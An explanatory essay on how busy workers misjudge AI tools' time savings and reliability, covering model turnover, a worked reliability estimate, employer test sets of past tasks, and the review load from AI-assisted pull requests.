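People who are short of time at work may use an AI tool because they expect it to be faster. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a large behavioural study in which AI assistance always reduced effort but did not always save time. Tasks could feel shorter simply because they took less effort. A busy person may therefore give an AI a task that she could have finished just as quickly herself, because she overestimates the time it saves, even if she has an accurate idea of how often the AI is right.

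That idea can also go out of date when a new model replaces the old one. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, counted 17 changes of lead on its index of AI capabilities between February 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks. Most workers do not switch tools each time the lead changes, but the count indicates roughly how quickly the model they have experience with can stop being the best available.

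Suppose a worker has seen an AI tool get 90 of 100 tasks right, and its provider then replaces the model. The new model gets 14 of the next 20 right. If she counts all 120 tasks equally, she will estimate the tool's reliability at 87%. If she gives the first 100 tasks the weight of only ten, her estimate will be 77%. The second approach is better if the models differ a lot, but it discards useful evidence if they are similar. She can choose sensibly between them only if she knows the model has changed. Even if the new model is better in general, it may not be better at her work.

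An employer could help by keeping a set of past tasks with known answers and running each new model on them. With 50 tasks, the result for a 90% reliable model has a standard error of about four percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a large drop in reliability before busy people have to discover it themselves, but not a change of two or three points. The tasks need to resemble current work, and they are less useful if the new model's training data included the answers.

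AI tools can also increase how much work people have to check. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported on 802 developers whose pull requests had roughly doubled. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another developer normally reviews before the team accepts it. Neither this study nor Epoch AI's count measured how reliable people judged AI to be, so any conclusion about those judgements is an inference.

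Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours a week and used to spend half an hour on each of 40 pull requests. If she now receives 80, she can spend 15 minutes on each or review half of them as thoroughly as before. If she hurries through all 80, she may miss more errors, and the AI that helped write the code may seem more reliable than it is. Some developers whom Padmakumar and colleagues interviewed had not realised that their programs contained certain features, so they could not have judged how well the AI had built those features.

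If the reviewer instead chooses 40 changes at random and reviews them properly, she learns as much about the AI each week as she did before. But twice as many changes will have gone through by the time she notices that the AI has got worse. The 40 she did not review may also contain errors, so this approach is suitable only if tests or another reviewer can catch the serious ones.
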